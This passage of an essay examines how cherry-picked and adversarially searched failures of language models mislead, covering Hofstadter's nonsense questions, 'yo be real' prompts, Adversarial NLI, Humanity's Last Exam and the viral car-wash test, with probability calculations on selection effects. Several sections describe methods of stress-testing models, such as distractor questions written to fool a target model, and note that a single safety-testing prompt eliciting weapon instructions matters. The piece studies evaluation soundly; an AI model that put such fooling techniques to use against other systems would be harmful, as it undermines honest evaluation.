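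Marcus and Davis were more careful in interpreting some of GPT-3's successes. One prompt described a photograph of Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, with Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. GPT-3 concluded that the photograph was a fake. Marcus and Davis warned readers not to infer that GPT-3 had compared the two dates, and suggested systematic experiments to find out which problems of this kind it could solve. The bleach and grape juice examples show that a single failure calls for the same experiments.

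### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 questions that have no sensible answer. In its answers, fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, a violin breaks into four parts if a jelly bean is dropped on it, and the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought it babbled because the huge amount of text it had absorbed included nothing about, for example, dropping a grain of salt on the Andromeda galaxy.

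Enthusiasts choose their examples too. He made the fair point that the people GPT-3 impressed had mostly asked it questions whose answers were in publicly available text, so they never found out how it handled other questions.

His own nine exchanges came from what he described as "all sorts of amusing probes", and he did not say how many others there were. He also did not state which GPT-3 model he and Bender used, the settings, or whether any text came before the questions. If all nine belonged to one session, the earlier absurd answers would have made later ones more likely. One of the questions, which asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, isn't clearly nonsense, because in 2015 a Sudanese refugee walked nearly all the way through the Channel Tunnel.

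The larger difficulty is that the answers fit two explanations. GPT-3 may have been unable to tell these questions from sensible ones, or it may have been able to but answered anyway, because in ordinary text an answer usually follows a question. Two years earlier, users of GPT-3 had found a way to test which explanation was right.

### "Yo be real"

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. It answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker included the prompt he used to start every session, which opened with a factual question about life expectancy and its answer. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then changed the prompt to introduce a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and he added two examples of nonsense. With this prompt, GPT-3 began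 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions.

In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti measured how well a prompt could get GPT-3 to tell nonsense questions from sensible ones. He wrote a longer prompt with more examples of both and set the temperature to 0. GPT-3 recognised 14 of 15 nonsense questions, such as "How many kidneys does a pencil have?", and 29 of 36 sensible ones. The only nonsense question it missed was how to calculate the volume of a square, which people get wrong too.

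When GPT-3 mistook sensible questions for nonsense, it was evidently relying in part on how closely they resembled the examples in Sabeti's prompt. It called "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense, and Sabeti noticed that every example beginning with "how" was a nonsense question. After he added two sensible ones, GPT-3 answered correctly, and he counted the question as a success. He also rewrote eight of his nonsense examples so that they made sense. GPT-3 still failed on six of them, replying "yo be real" when he asked how to spackle a wall or why Hawaii has so many rainbows. He left all eight out of his totals.

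After Hofstadter's essay appeared, "rictic", a user of the forum LessWrong, tried the method on Hofstadter's and Bender's questions. In the prompt, rictic told GPT-3 to answer questions about things that had happened and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. A coin toss decided whether each question would be real or nonsense, and rictic published the whole output of the only attempt. GPT-3 reliably told the two kinds apart.

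This result counts against Hofstadter's claim that GPT-3 had no inkling that the questions were odd. It doesn't show that GPT-3 understood what a bridge or a country is, because the warning made the task much easier. If one question in 10,000 is nonsense, a reader without a warning needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely to come from a nonsense question as from a sensible one to be 80 per cent sure that a particular question is nonsense. If a warning leads the reader to expect one nonsense question in three, evidence 8 times as likely is enough. A crude cue might provide that much. The words "Obama" and "prime number" seldom occur in the same sensible sentence, and a program could use this without knowing what either means.

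### Davis's counter-test

Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was using a cue of this kind. Davis (2022) predicted that with rictic's prompt, GPT-3 would separate ordinary questions from unusual ones, and so would say "yo be real" to sensible but strange questions. He also saw a flaw in the prompt, since people might say "be real" to a sensible question whose answer they could not possibly know.

He therefore told GPT-3 to give the answer if it could, to reply "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but it could not answer, and to reply "yo be real" if the question was pure nonsense. He gave one example of each, using Hofstadter and Bender's question about pieces of sound in a cloud as the nonsense example. He then asked questions that probably nobody had asked before, and published every one he ran with this prompt.

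GPT-3 labelled three sensible questions as nonsense, as Davis had predicted. Two of them were whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" to many easy questions, including whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. When it gave an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. It correctly answered that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but wrongly gave the same answer for 7 April.

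Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart but was "certainly not reliable", and that the sample was very small. His results only partly support his hypothesis. If GPT-3 had sorted questions purely by how unusual they were, it should have said "yo be real" when he asked whether Lady Gaga's lawyer owns a Schnauzer, or whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's licence. It said "I don't know" to both. It did draw a reasonable distinction between the name of the prophet Amos's mother ("I don't know") and the name of his pet lobster ("yo be real").

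The new wording did not cause the mistakes about nonsense. When Davis reran some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt, GPT-3 again answered "yo be real" to those that had received that answer before. The GPT-3 of 2022 could apparently distinguish absurd questions from sensible ones, though only roughly, and it did so only when the prompt called for it. Hofstadter and Bender's nine transcripts had shown that it answered nonsense seriously by default, but they could not show why.

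### Hofstadter's change of mind

In 2022 Hofstadter wrote that machine consciousness was at least decades away, though he asked readers not to hold him to it because the world was changing faster than he had expected. But in a podcast interview released in June 2023, he said that with more advanced systems, such as GPT-4, it felt as though there was something that deserved the word "I". He thought AI might become far more intelligent than people, perhaps in five years or perhaps in twenty. He found this terrifying and said some of his most basic beliefs were collapsing.

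The pace of progress, from the chess and Go programs to translation and then the new language models, changed Hofstadter's mind. He did not withdraw the nonsense questions or say that he had misread them. He had believed that rigid machines would need hundreds of years to come near the human mind, and he was also surprised that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction. He still said that the models made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, and Gary Smith learned of the 2024 goat exchange through him. He evidently did not regard such mistakes as good evidence of what later systems could not do.

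### What a transcript has to report

"GPT-3" was the name of a family of models, and rictic specified that the "yo be real" answers came from text-davinci-002 at the default settings. Anyone with access could then have repeated the test, which wasn't possible with Hofstadter and Bender's questions. For a current chatbot, the equivalent information includes the exact model, the date, whether the critic used the app or the API, and the reasoning mode.

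A transcript also needs the full, exact prompt, including whatever came before the question. In one test from the 2020 list, GPT-3 had to continue a passage in which a court draws sixty potential jurors and releases 38, "resulting in a jury of". It wrote "twelve" and went on with numbers that did not add up. Marcus and Davis then found a typing error, an extra space at the end of the prompt that a screenshot would not have shown. Without the space, GPT-3 gave the correct number, 22. The space mattered because it changed how the software split the text into tokens.

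The number of attempts matters most when the critic has tried several wordings. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) includes the answer about Sally's dead cow that Marcus used, along with others. Davis asked GPT-3 when the cow would be alive again, using six wordings. Two of the replies were nine months. The others involved food and water, a museum display, Judgment Day, and a vet with a defibrillator, although the last reply added that the cow would more likely remain dead. When Davis asked whether the cow would ever be alive again, the answer was no.

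With the whole set, a reader can begin to test Marcus's explanation of the mistake. The last reply suggests that the word "when" caused part of the trouble, but it came from a single run at temperature 0.7. But in another reply, when asked how much milk the dead cow would produce in the next week, GPT-3 gave two answers, none and 49 gallons. It had the relevant fact but did not use it consistently, which fits Marcus's view better than the idea that only the question was at fault.

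Critics should say what they left out. Davis described his examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and disclosed that he had omitted about ten runs in which GPT-3 gave the right answer to a story about two children and a cat. He also gave the dates, interface and temperature. His examples are still hand-picked, but readers know roughly how selective he was. Marcus and Davis's readers know that AI Dungeon answered some of the 2020 questions reasonably, but without a count of those questions they can't judge how rare the failures were.

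## What searching for failures does to the evidence

Critics often find their examples by adversarial search, which means trying questions on a model until one makes it fail. The more questions a critic tries, the less a single failure proves. The three calculations below use simple probability to illustrate how much less it proves. Their numbers are invented and do not estimate how often any real model fails.

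### How easy it is to find a failure

Suppose a model wrongly answers a proportion p of questions of some kind. The chance that it gets n of them right in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one failure in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the model errs 1 per cent of the time, a critic who asks 300 questions has a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. In general, a 95 per cent chance takes about 3/p questions, or about 30 for a model that errs 10 per cent of the time and 3,000 for one that errs 0.1 per cent of the time.

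One person needs patience to ask 300 questions, but the users of a popular chatbot together ask far more. If a million people each ask one question and the model errs once in 100,000 answers, about ten of them will get a mistake. If those ten post their mistakes, other people will see them but not the roughly 999,990 correct answers.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another, and that p stays constant. The answers are not independent if the 300 questions are small variations on one riddle. In the extreme case, the model gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, and the chance of finding a failure stays at 1 per cent however many the critic asks. Nor does p stay constant if critics learn from each answer what to try next. The failure rate then rises, and they find a mistake sooner than the formula predicts.

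### What a failure proves after a search

Suppose a system that understands a subject gets 10 per cent of questions about it wrong, and a system that does not understand it gets 90 per cent wrong. A critic picks one question in advance and gets a wrong answer. A wrong answer is nine times as likely from the system that does not understand, so a reader who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be 90 per cent sure that the system does not understand.

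If the critic tried 50 questions and published one wrong answer without mentioning the rest, the reader learns only that at least one of the 50 answers was wrong. This is practically certain for the system that does not understand and 99.5 per cent likely for the one that does. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.005, down from 9, so the reader's confidence that the system does not understand should rise from 50 per cent to 50.1 per cent.

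| Questions tried | Chance of at least one failure if the system understands | Chance if it does not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| 2 | 19% | 99% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 41% | almost 100% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65% | almost 100% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 99.5% | almost 100% | 1.005 |

The full results would be much more informative. With these numbers, each wrong answer multiplies the odds against understanding by nine, and each right answer divides them by nine. If a critic gets two right answers, then a wrong one, and stops there, the three answers together favour understanding by 9 to 1, but someone who sees only the third would conclude the opposite.

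This calculation also assumes that the results on the 50 questions are independent. If the questions are so alike that a system gets all of them right or all of them wrong, they amount to one question, and the ratio stays at 9. Real questions about one subject probably fall somewhere between fully independent and that alike.

The calculation also treats all wrong answers as equal, which is unfair to critics who publish a revealing one. Suppose a particular kind of mistake occurs in 10 per cent of answers from a system that does not understand and 0.1 per cent of answers from one that does. A single unselected mistake of this kind favours "does not understand" by 100 to 1. After a search through 50 questions, the ratio is still about 20 to 1, because a system that understands would probably not make the mistake even once in 50 answers. GPT-4's reference to months that were no longer in the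 birthday puzzle may have been a mistake of this kind, but the critic needs evidence that the mistake is that rare in systems that understand.

### What happens when someone asks again

Cases that people select for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it also applies to questions selected because a model failed them.

Suppose a model's chance of failure varies from question to question according to a Beta(1,9) distribution, a standard curve for describing how a probability varies. The average chance of failure is then 10 per cent. About three questions in five have a chance below that, and only about one in 500 has a chance above 50 per cent. If the model is asked 1,100 such questions once each and fails 110, it can be expected to fail only 20 of those 110 when asked them again. This is because the average chance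 of failing the same question twice is 1 in 55, and dividing this by the 1 in 10 chance of failing it once gives 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

If a model gets 110 of 1,100 questions wrong and then answers 90 of those 110 correctly on a retest, 82 per cent of the failures look "fixed", although nobody has changed the model. If it also gets about 90 of the other 990 questions wrong on the retest, the total is 110 again. A person who retests only the published failures sees the 90 improvements and misses the 90 new mistakes.

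The 82 per cent figure depends on how failure rates are distributed across questions. If every question had the same 10 per cent chance of failure, 90 per cent of the failures would disappear on a second try. If the model always failed a tenth of the questions and never failed the others, none would disappear. Some real failures do recur in every run. The calculation also assumes that the second run is independent of the first, but at temperature 0 the model may repeat its answer. A critic who has seen the model fail a question three times in a row has a stronger example, but with this distribution the model would still fail only 31 per cent of the time on the fourth try.

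### Test sets made of failures

Researchers also search for failures deliberately and on a large scale. An adversarially collected test set consists of questions that its makers kept because some target model got them wrong. One of the best known is the work of Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*. NLI stands for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The models involved are now history, but the method is still instructive. Each round worked as follows:

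1. The researchers trained a target model. In round one this was BERT, a language model from 2018.
2. They gave a paid writer a passage and one of the three labels, and asked for a statement that fitted the label but would fool the model.
3. The model classified the statement, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each label. If it was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in round one and ten times in later rounds.
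4. If it was wrong, other people checked the label. When two of them agreed with the writer, the researchers kept the example.
5. The test set contained only examples that had fooled the model and passed this check. Those the model got right could go only into the training data for the next, stronger model.

In one example, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The writer needed a statement that was definitely correct, and wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model answered "neither".

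BERT scored exactly 0 per cent on the round one test set because the researchers included only questions it had got wrong. Random guessing would have scored 33 per cent. The same model scored 91.3 per cent on SNLI, an ordinary test of the same task. Even when the writers were trying to fool it, the checkers confirmed mistakes on only 18 per cent of their statements. A reader who saw only the zero would badly misjudge the model.

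The target model also determines what the test set contains. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had an expert sort 3,200 of the examples by the reasoning they required. Numbers mattered in 40.8 per cent of the examples from round one but only 20.3 per cent from round three. Williams and colleagues had expected such a drop because the later models had trained on earlier examples involving numbers, so writers had to find other ways to fool them. (Round three also drew on news, fiction and other new sources, which may explain part of the change.) A test set may therefore contain few questions about numbers because the target model was good at them.

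### How skilled searchers work

Ordinary crowdworkers wrote the examples for *Adversarial NLI*. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, described how a team of linguists and computer scientists won a contest to write questions that a particular model would answer wrongly. Each team wrote 100 questions about short passages, and each answer had to be a phrase from the passage. The model got 62 per cent of the winning team's questions wrong, pending the organisers' checks.

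Before writing their official entries, they tried out a long list of possible attacks. The model held up surprisingly well against many of them, so they used only the ones that worked best. They spent five to ten minutes on a passage and skipped some that seemed too simple or offered no good way to mislead the model.

Distractors were among their most successful attacks. One passage described wide belts of dust around stars, with radii over 50 astronomical units, and narrow belts, with radii of 20 to 30 units and "relatively sharp boundaries". The team asked how to classify a belt with a radius of 80 to 90 units and relatively sharp boundaries. The correct answer was "wide" because of the radius, but the model answered "narrow", apparently because the wording matched the description of narrow belts. An altered river-crossing puzzle misleads a model in much the same way, since most of its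 words match the familiar version.

The team also used questions that mislead the reader at first, such as "Who is the director of the movie directing?" They noted that such sentences are probably hard for people too, although people can work them out given time. The 62 per cent rate therefore reflects the team's skill as well as the model's weakness. It would presumably have been lower if they had used every attack on their list equally often.

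### Bowman's argument about scores

Bowman argued that absolute scores on adversarially collected test sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect enough of them to make a test on which it scores zero. That score shows only that the model is imperfect and that the search for its mistakes succeeded. Models that are similar enough to it will also do badly on the test, whatever their general ability.

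A person could also score 0 per cent on a test built this way. Many disagreements about language inference are matters of judgement, so even a careful, well-qualified person will sometimes differ from the majority, and a test could be made up of only those cases. *Adversarial NLI* includes a debatable example. The passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the statement is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 years old and 15 years old. The writer and two checkers called the statement definitely correct, because two films have that title and the year was 2019. The model labelled it definitely incorrect, and plenty of people might have done the same.

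In the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman added that these sets distort comparisons between models. For example, when Nie and colleagues trained BERT and the stronger model RoBERTa on the same ordinary data, RoBERTa did better on both ordinary tests, scoring 92.6 per cent on SNLI against BERT's 91.3. On the round two questions, however, RoBERTa scored only 25.4 per cent and BERT 28.9. Writers had collected those questions by fooling versions of RoBERTa, which lowered its score relative to BERT's.

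Researchers have nevertheless cited such scores as evidence about understanding. Bowman found a paper that used the *Adversarial NLI* results to claim that language models ignore negation. Another paper used results on similarly filtered data to argue that "no actual language understanding is taking place". A critic's list of ten hand-picked failures has the same defect, because it includes only questions the model got wrong, so the model's score is zero. The 2020 list by Marcus and Davis partly shares this defect, because they had dropped every question that AI Dungeon answered reasonably.

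### Humanity's Last Exam

The method is still in use. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised the project and attracted the experts with a $500,000 prize fund. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in January 2026.

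Before submitting a question, each expert had to try it on leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no picture. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 qualifying questions, from which human reviewers selected the final set.

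At the launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6 per cent and o1 8.0 per cent. Phan and colleagues wrote that the low scores were "partially by design". They attributed the non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers, which makes this a real case of regression to the mean. Some of the correct answers may have other causes, because the filter let through multiple-choice questions that one model had answered correctly, and reviewers helped to revise questions after the filtering.

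The effect was also far smaller than in the invented example, where 82 per cent of failures disappeared. Each of these four models still failed at least 92 per cent of the questions. The organisers had required several models to fail each question, which selects questions that are hard for all of them. A model is also unlikely to guess an answer such as the number of tendons in a hummingbird's tail. The expected regression therefore depends on how hard the questions are.

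Other models of the time, which had played no part in the filtering, did not do much better as a group. On the questions without pictures, Grok 2 scored 3.2 per cent, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6.6 and DeepSeek-R1 8.5, compared with 7.8 for o1. o3-mini did better, with 13.4 per cent, but it's hard to say how much of its lead over o1 was due to greater ability, because the filtering had used o1 but not o3-mini.

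Scores have risen sharply since then. In April 2025 the best result on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) was 18.57 per cent. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5, with an older model as a fallback, led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5 per cent. Artificial Analysis also uses only the 2,158 questions without pictures and takes one answer to each. The comparison with the 13.4 per cent at launch is inexact because the organisers revised the set in 2025 and the graders differ. But random variation between runs gave most of the original targets less than 5 per cent, far too little to explain a rise of about 42 points.

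Some of the remaining errors may also reflect faults in the official answers rather than limits of the models. Phan and colleagues audited the public questions and estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer 15.4 per cent of the time. On a sample from biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18 per cent, and it would have been 25 per cent if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. A model that gave the best available answer to every question might therefore score well below 100 per cent.

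An article from the University of Sydney (2026) about the exam says that language models "don't really learn". It also quotes the organisers' warning that a high score would show at most expert-level performance on questions with definite answers. Low scores need a similar warning, because the organisers chose questions that the models of 2024 had failed. The launch scores therefore can't show how much those models knew about biology or mathematics in general, let alone whether they had learned anything.

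### When searching is the right method

It is still reasonable to search for failures. Nie and colleagues compared their writers to "white hat" hackers, who attack a system to find its weak points before somebody else does. Random sampling finds rare weaknesses slowly. If a model fails one question in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 random questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

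The failures can also help improve a model. Training BERT on examples from round one raised its score on the round one test set from 0 to 44.2 per cent, but raised its score on the round three set only from 28.8 to 29.3 per cent, so the training mostly helped with the kinds of question that the writers had already found. Bowman considers adversarial collection promising for training data and for analysing model behaviour, and objects only to its use for benchmark test sets. Williams and colleagues wrote that failure cases "alone are not sufficient" for improving models, because researchers also need to know which kinds of reasoning cause the failures.

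In safety testing, one failure can matter however long it took to find. If a tester finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, an attacker needs only that prompt and can share it, even if 10,000 others did not work. One failure also disproves a claim that a system will never do something, and a rare failure happens regularly when enough people use the system. But it is possible to understand a subject and still make mistakes about it, so a single failure that would block a model's release may be very weak evidence about what the model understands.

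People who search for failures can preserve much of the evidence by counting their attempts and successes. Nie and colleagues reported that confirmed mistakes fell from 18 per cent of the writers' statements in round one to 8 per cent in round two, while the average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. The rise in tries is less informative than it looks, because they had also raised the limit from five to ten. Still, these counts show how hard people had to work to fool each model, which test scores don't measure.

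### Enthusiasts select too

People who admire language models choose their examples in the same way. In 2020, a forum post called *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* listed ways users could fool themselves. They could undo a bad continuation and try again, cut off the end of a long one, and stop as soon as they got something good. They then shared the interesting transcripts but not the dull failures, and other people passed on the most impressive ones. The formula for finding a failure also applies to successes. If a model writes a good poem once in 100 attempts, someone who asks for 300 poems has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one good one.

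A selected success shows that the model can produce such a text, but not how often it does. One person who replied to the post estimated that selection can make good samples look as common as bad ones when only one in 100 is good. They also argued that bad prompts and settings can make a model look worse by far more than selection makes it look better, and that critics like sharing bad samples even more than enthusiasts like sharing good ones. They gave no counts to support either argument.

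Suppose a model gets a certain question right half the time, and its runs are independent. In ten runs, it has a 99.8 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer and at least one wrong one. An enthusiast and a critic could then publish opposite conclusions from the same ten runs, each with a genuine transcript. Another participant in the discussion had begun to note retries and to include some of GPT-3's failed runs, but doubted that numbers alone would correct the impression, because reading that only 30 per cent of the answers were right is not the same as seeing the other 70 per cent.

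## Asking one question many times, of models and of people

On 15 February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin posted a question he had put to four chat assistants. He wanted to wash his car, the car wash was 50 metres away, and he asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant all told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to this post. The question spread quickly, and IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes one user as saying, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test".

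Four answers are weak evidence of how often models get the question wrong. But the question is short and easy to repeat word for word, so other people could soon measure what Kévin had noticed.

### Fifty-three models

Four days after the post, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported how 53 models answered the same question. The article appeared on the website of Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one service, along with tools for supplying models with context. The article advertises those tools, so Opper benefits if readers think models are unreliable without them. However, Opper also put the data from every run online, where anyone can check it.

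Each model had to choose between "drive" and "walk" and fill in a field with its reasoning. Wunderlich used no system prompt and left all settings at the providers' defaults. In a single run per model, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were right every time, another 15 models were right in some runs, and 33 were never right. (In a later session at Opper, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 still favoured walking, but all five models in another Opper session, with slightly different wording, chose driving.)

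The single run was misleading for some models. Perplexity's Sonar was right in the single run and wrong in all ten repeats. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong in the single run and right in six of the ten repeats. Someone with one screenshot from each would have concluded that Sonar was better at this question.

As a group, the models did about as well in the single runs as in the repeats. They were right in 11 of the 53 single runs (21 per cent) and, by a count of Wunderlich's results, in 106 of the 530 repeats (20 per cent). The 42 models that failed the single run also failed 94 per cent of their repeats, so bad luck in sampling doesn't explain this viral failure. Most people who got a wrong answer from one of these models would have got another by asking again. The 11 models that passed the single run were less consistent, answering correctly in 75 per cent of their repeats.

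### How much ten runs can show

Ten runs are too few to measure any one model precisely. GPT-5 was right in seven of ten, which gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 93 per cent for its long-run success rate. The table gives the interval for each score, assuming that the runs are independent.

| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models | Compatible long-run success rate |
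|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 69–100% |
| 8 | 2 | 44–97% |
| 7 | 1 | 35–93% |
| 6 | 1 | 26–88% |
| 5 | 1 | 19–81% |
| 4 | 3 | 12–74% |
| 2 | 3 | 3–56% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.3–45% |
| 0 | 33 | 0–31% |

A model that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of getting ten out of ten, so a perfect score doesn't mean a model is always right. Wunderlich's list includes Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, the second time apparently in a version hosted in Europe. It scored four out of ten in one entry and two in the other, a difference that chance can easily explain.

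Even so, the three groups do differ. Wunderlich sorted the models by their ten repeats, so the earlier single runs provide an independent check. All five models that were right in all ten repeats had also passed the single run, compared with 5 of the 15 that were sometimes right and 1 of the 33 that were never right.

The settings may have affected the results too. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said that the models that fail this question are typically the smaller ones or those with "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly support this. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times, and the non-reasoning version was never right. But Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro was also never right, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of Google's small models, was right every time.

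Some of the right answers came from poor reasoning. Sonar's one correct answer came with the argument that walking burns calories, that producing food to replace them causes pollution, and that driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. The same argument appeared in the ten repeats, but there the answer was to walk. Sonar Pro's four correct answers also relied on emissions from calories rather than the need to have the car at the wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the wrong answer, "walk", even though its response included the point that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash anyway.

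### Stating the task first

Wunderlich wrote that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that gave no right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the 33, but Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, got the correct answer from it most of the time by changing the instructions.

Jo, an independent researcher who works on a program that coaches people in job interviews, asked Claude the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. The distance was 100 metres instead of 50. With no instructions, Claude never recommended driving. Telling it that it was an expert adviser made no difference. When Jo also told it to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result, Claude recommended driving in 17 of the 20 runs.

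In another condition, Jo left out this procedure and instead gave Claude facts about the user, including that she was at home and that her car was in the driveway. Claude then recommended driving in 6 runs, or 30 per cent. With both the procedure and the facts, it did so in 19 runs, and with further background information, in all 20. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 20 runs. The 85 per cent, for example, is compatible with a long-run rate between about 62 and 97 per cent. But a difference as large as that between 17 and 6 is unlikely to arise by chance.

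The instruction to state the task contained no information about cars or car washes. Jo argues that once Claude has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, "drive" is the natural continuation. In all 17 successful runs, Claude's statement of the task was mainly about the car, and in the three failures it was about the person. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, Claude also corrected itself in 95 per cent of the runs with no instructions, although the question practically gives the answer away.

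Twenty wrong answers out of twenty therefore did not show that Claude didn't know a car has to be at the car wash. It had at least some of the competence, but its performance on the bare question didn't reveal it. A high failure rate on one wording shows that the failure is reliable, which a screenshot can't show, but it doesn't show what causes the failure.

The right answer in Jo's experiment was always "drive", so an instruction that simply made Claude favour driving would also have raised its score. Checking for this requires pairing the question with a similar one whose right answer is "walk". Li and colleagues tried similar prompts on such pairs with four other models and found almost no improvement.

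### A longer prompt

Jo began the first study because the interview program had answered "drive" when other chatbots answered "walk". *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up from the next month, reported that the program now answered "walk" and that the original observation could not be reproduced. The program's prompt had grown to more than 60 lines. It still told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result, but it also told the model to "lead with specifics" and to keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words.

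Jo tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with both prompts. With the ten-line prompt from the first study, the model recommended driving in all 20 runs, and then in all 100 runs of a larger check. With the long prompt, it recommended driving in none of 20 runs when the program described one job candidate and in 6 of 20 when it described another. Both prompts contained the same four steps, but the steps lost most or all of their benefit in the long one.

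Jo thinks the long prompt made Claude state its conclusion before it had done any reasoning. In one separate trial, Claude began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the steps, noticed that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. This trial fits Jo's explanation, but it wasn't typical. In the condition where Claude never recommended driving, none of its 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be there, so the correct reasoning didn't simply come too late. The long prompt also differed from the short one in its length, its word limits and its instruction to play a job candidate, and Jo didn't test these separately. Jo also didn't ask Claude Sonnet 4.6 the bare question, so the follow-up doesn't show how much of the perfect score was due to the short prompt and how much to the newer model.

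The order of reasoning and answer could matter for Wunderlich's results too. Every model had to give both a choice and its reasoning, but Wunderlich doesn't say which came first. If the choice came first, the reasoning could not have influenced it, except in models that do some hidden reasoning before they reply.

### Knowing the problem and going along anyway

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, looked for the same gap between having knowledge and using it in a much larger set of questions. They collected 1,145 tasks that cannot work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and refused to carry out the task in 54.8 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues note that this figure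 does not estimate how often such mistakes occur in everyday use, because they used a model's wrong answers to select and rewrite the questions.

Wu and colleagues then returned to cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but carried out the task anyway. When asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, each model gave a fully correct answer in more than 90 per cent of these cases. The researchers concluded that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence", meaning that the models have the knowledge but the question fails to bring it out.

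This is convincing for the cases they tested, but in those cases the models had already shown some awareness of the problem. In 29 to 60 per cent of all answers, depending on the model, the model never mentioned the problem, and Wu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on those answers. Some of those failures may have been due to missing knowledge.

### Ten thousand people

Wunderlich opened the article by writing that "any human instinctively knows" one must drive. To test this, Opper had a company called Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive".

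Rapidata places short surveys in mobile apps, including games, where users can answer one instead of watching an advertisement. The company says it screens out people who give unreliable answers, but respondents had nothing to gain from getting this question right. With 10,000 answers, the sampling error is only about one percentage point. The larger uncertainty is how carefully people read the question. If everyone who read it properly chose "drive" and the rest picked at random, half of the rest would also have chosen "drive", so 57 per cent of respondents must have picked at random. That seems high, so some people probably read the question and still chose "walk". Wunderlich does not report asking an easy comparison question, which would have shown how many people were paying attention.

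Wunderlich says that people, who averaged 71.5 per cent, did better than 48 of the 53 models. In Wunderlich's own results the number is 46, since seven models scored eight or ten out of ten and the rest scored 70 per cent or less. Even 46 is more precise than the data allow. GPT-5, for example, got seven out of ten, but its long-run rate could be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent, so it can't be ranked below people.

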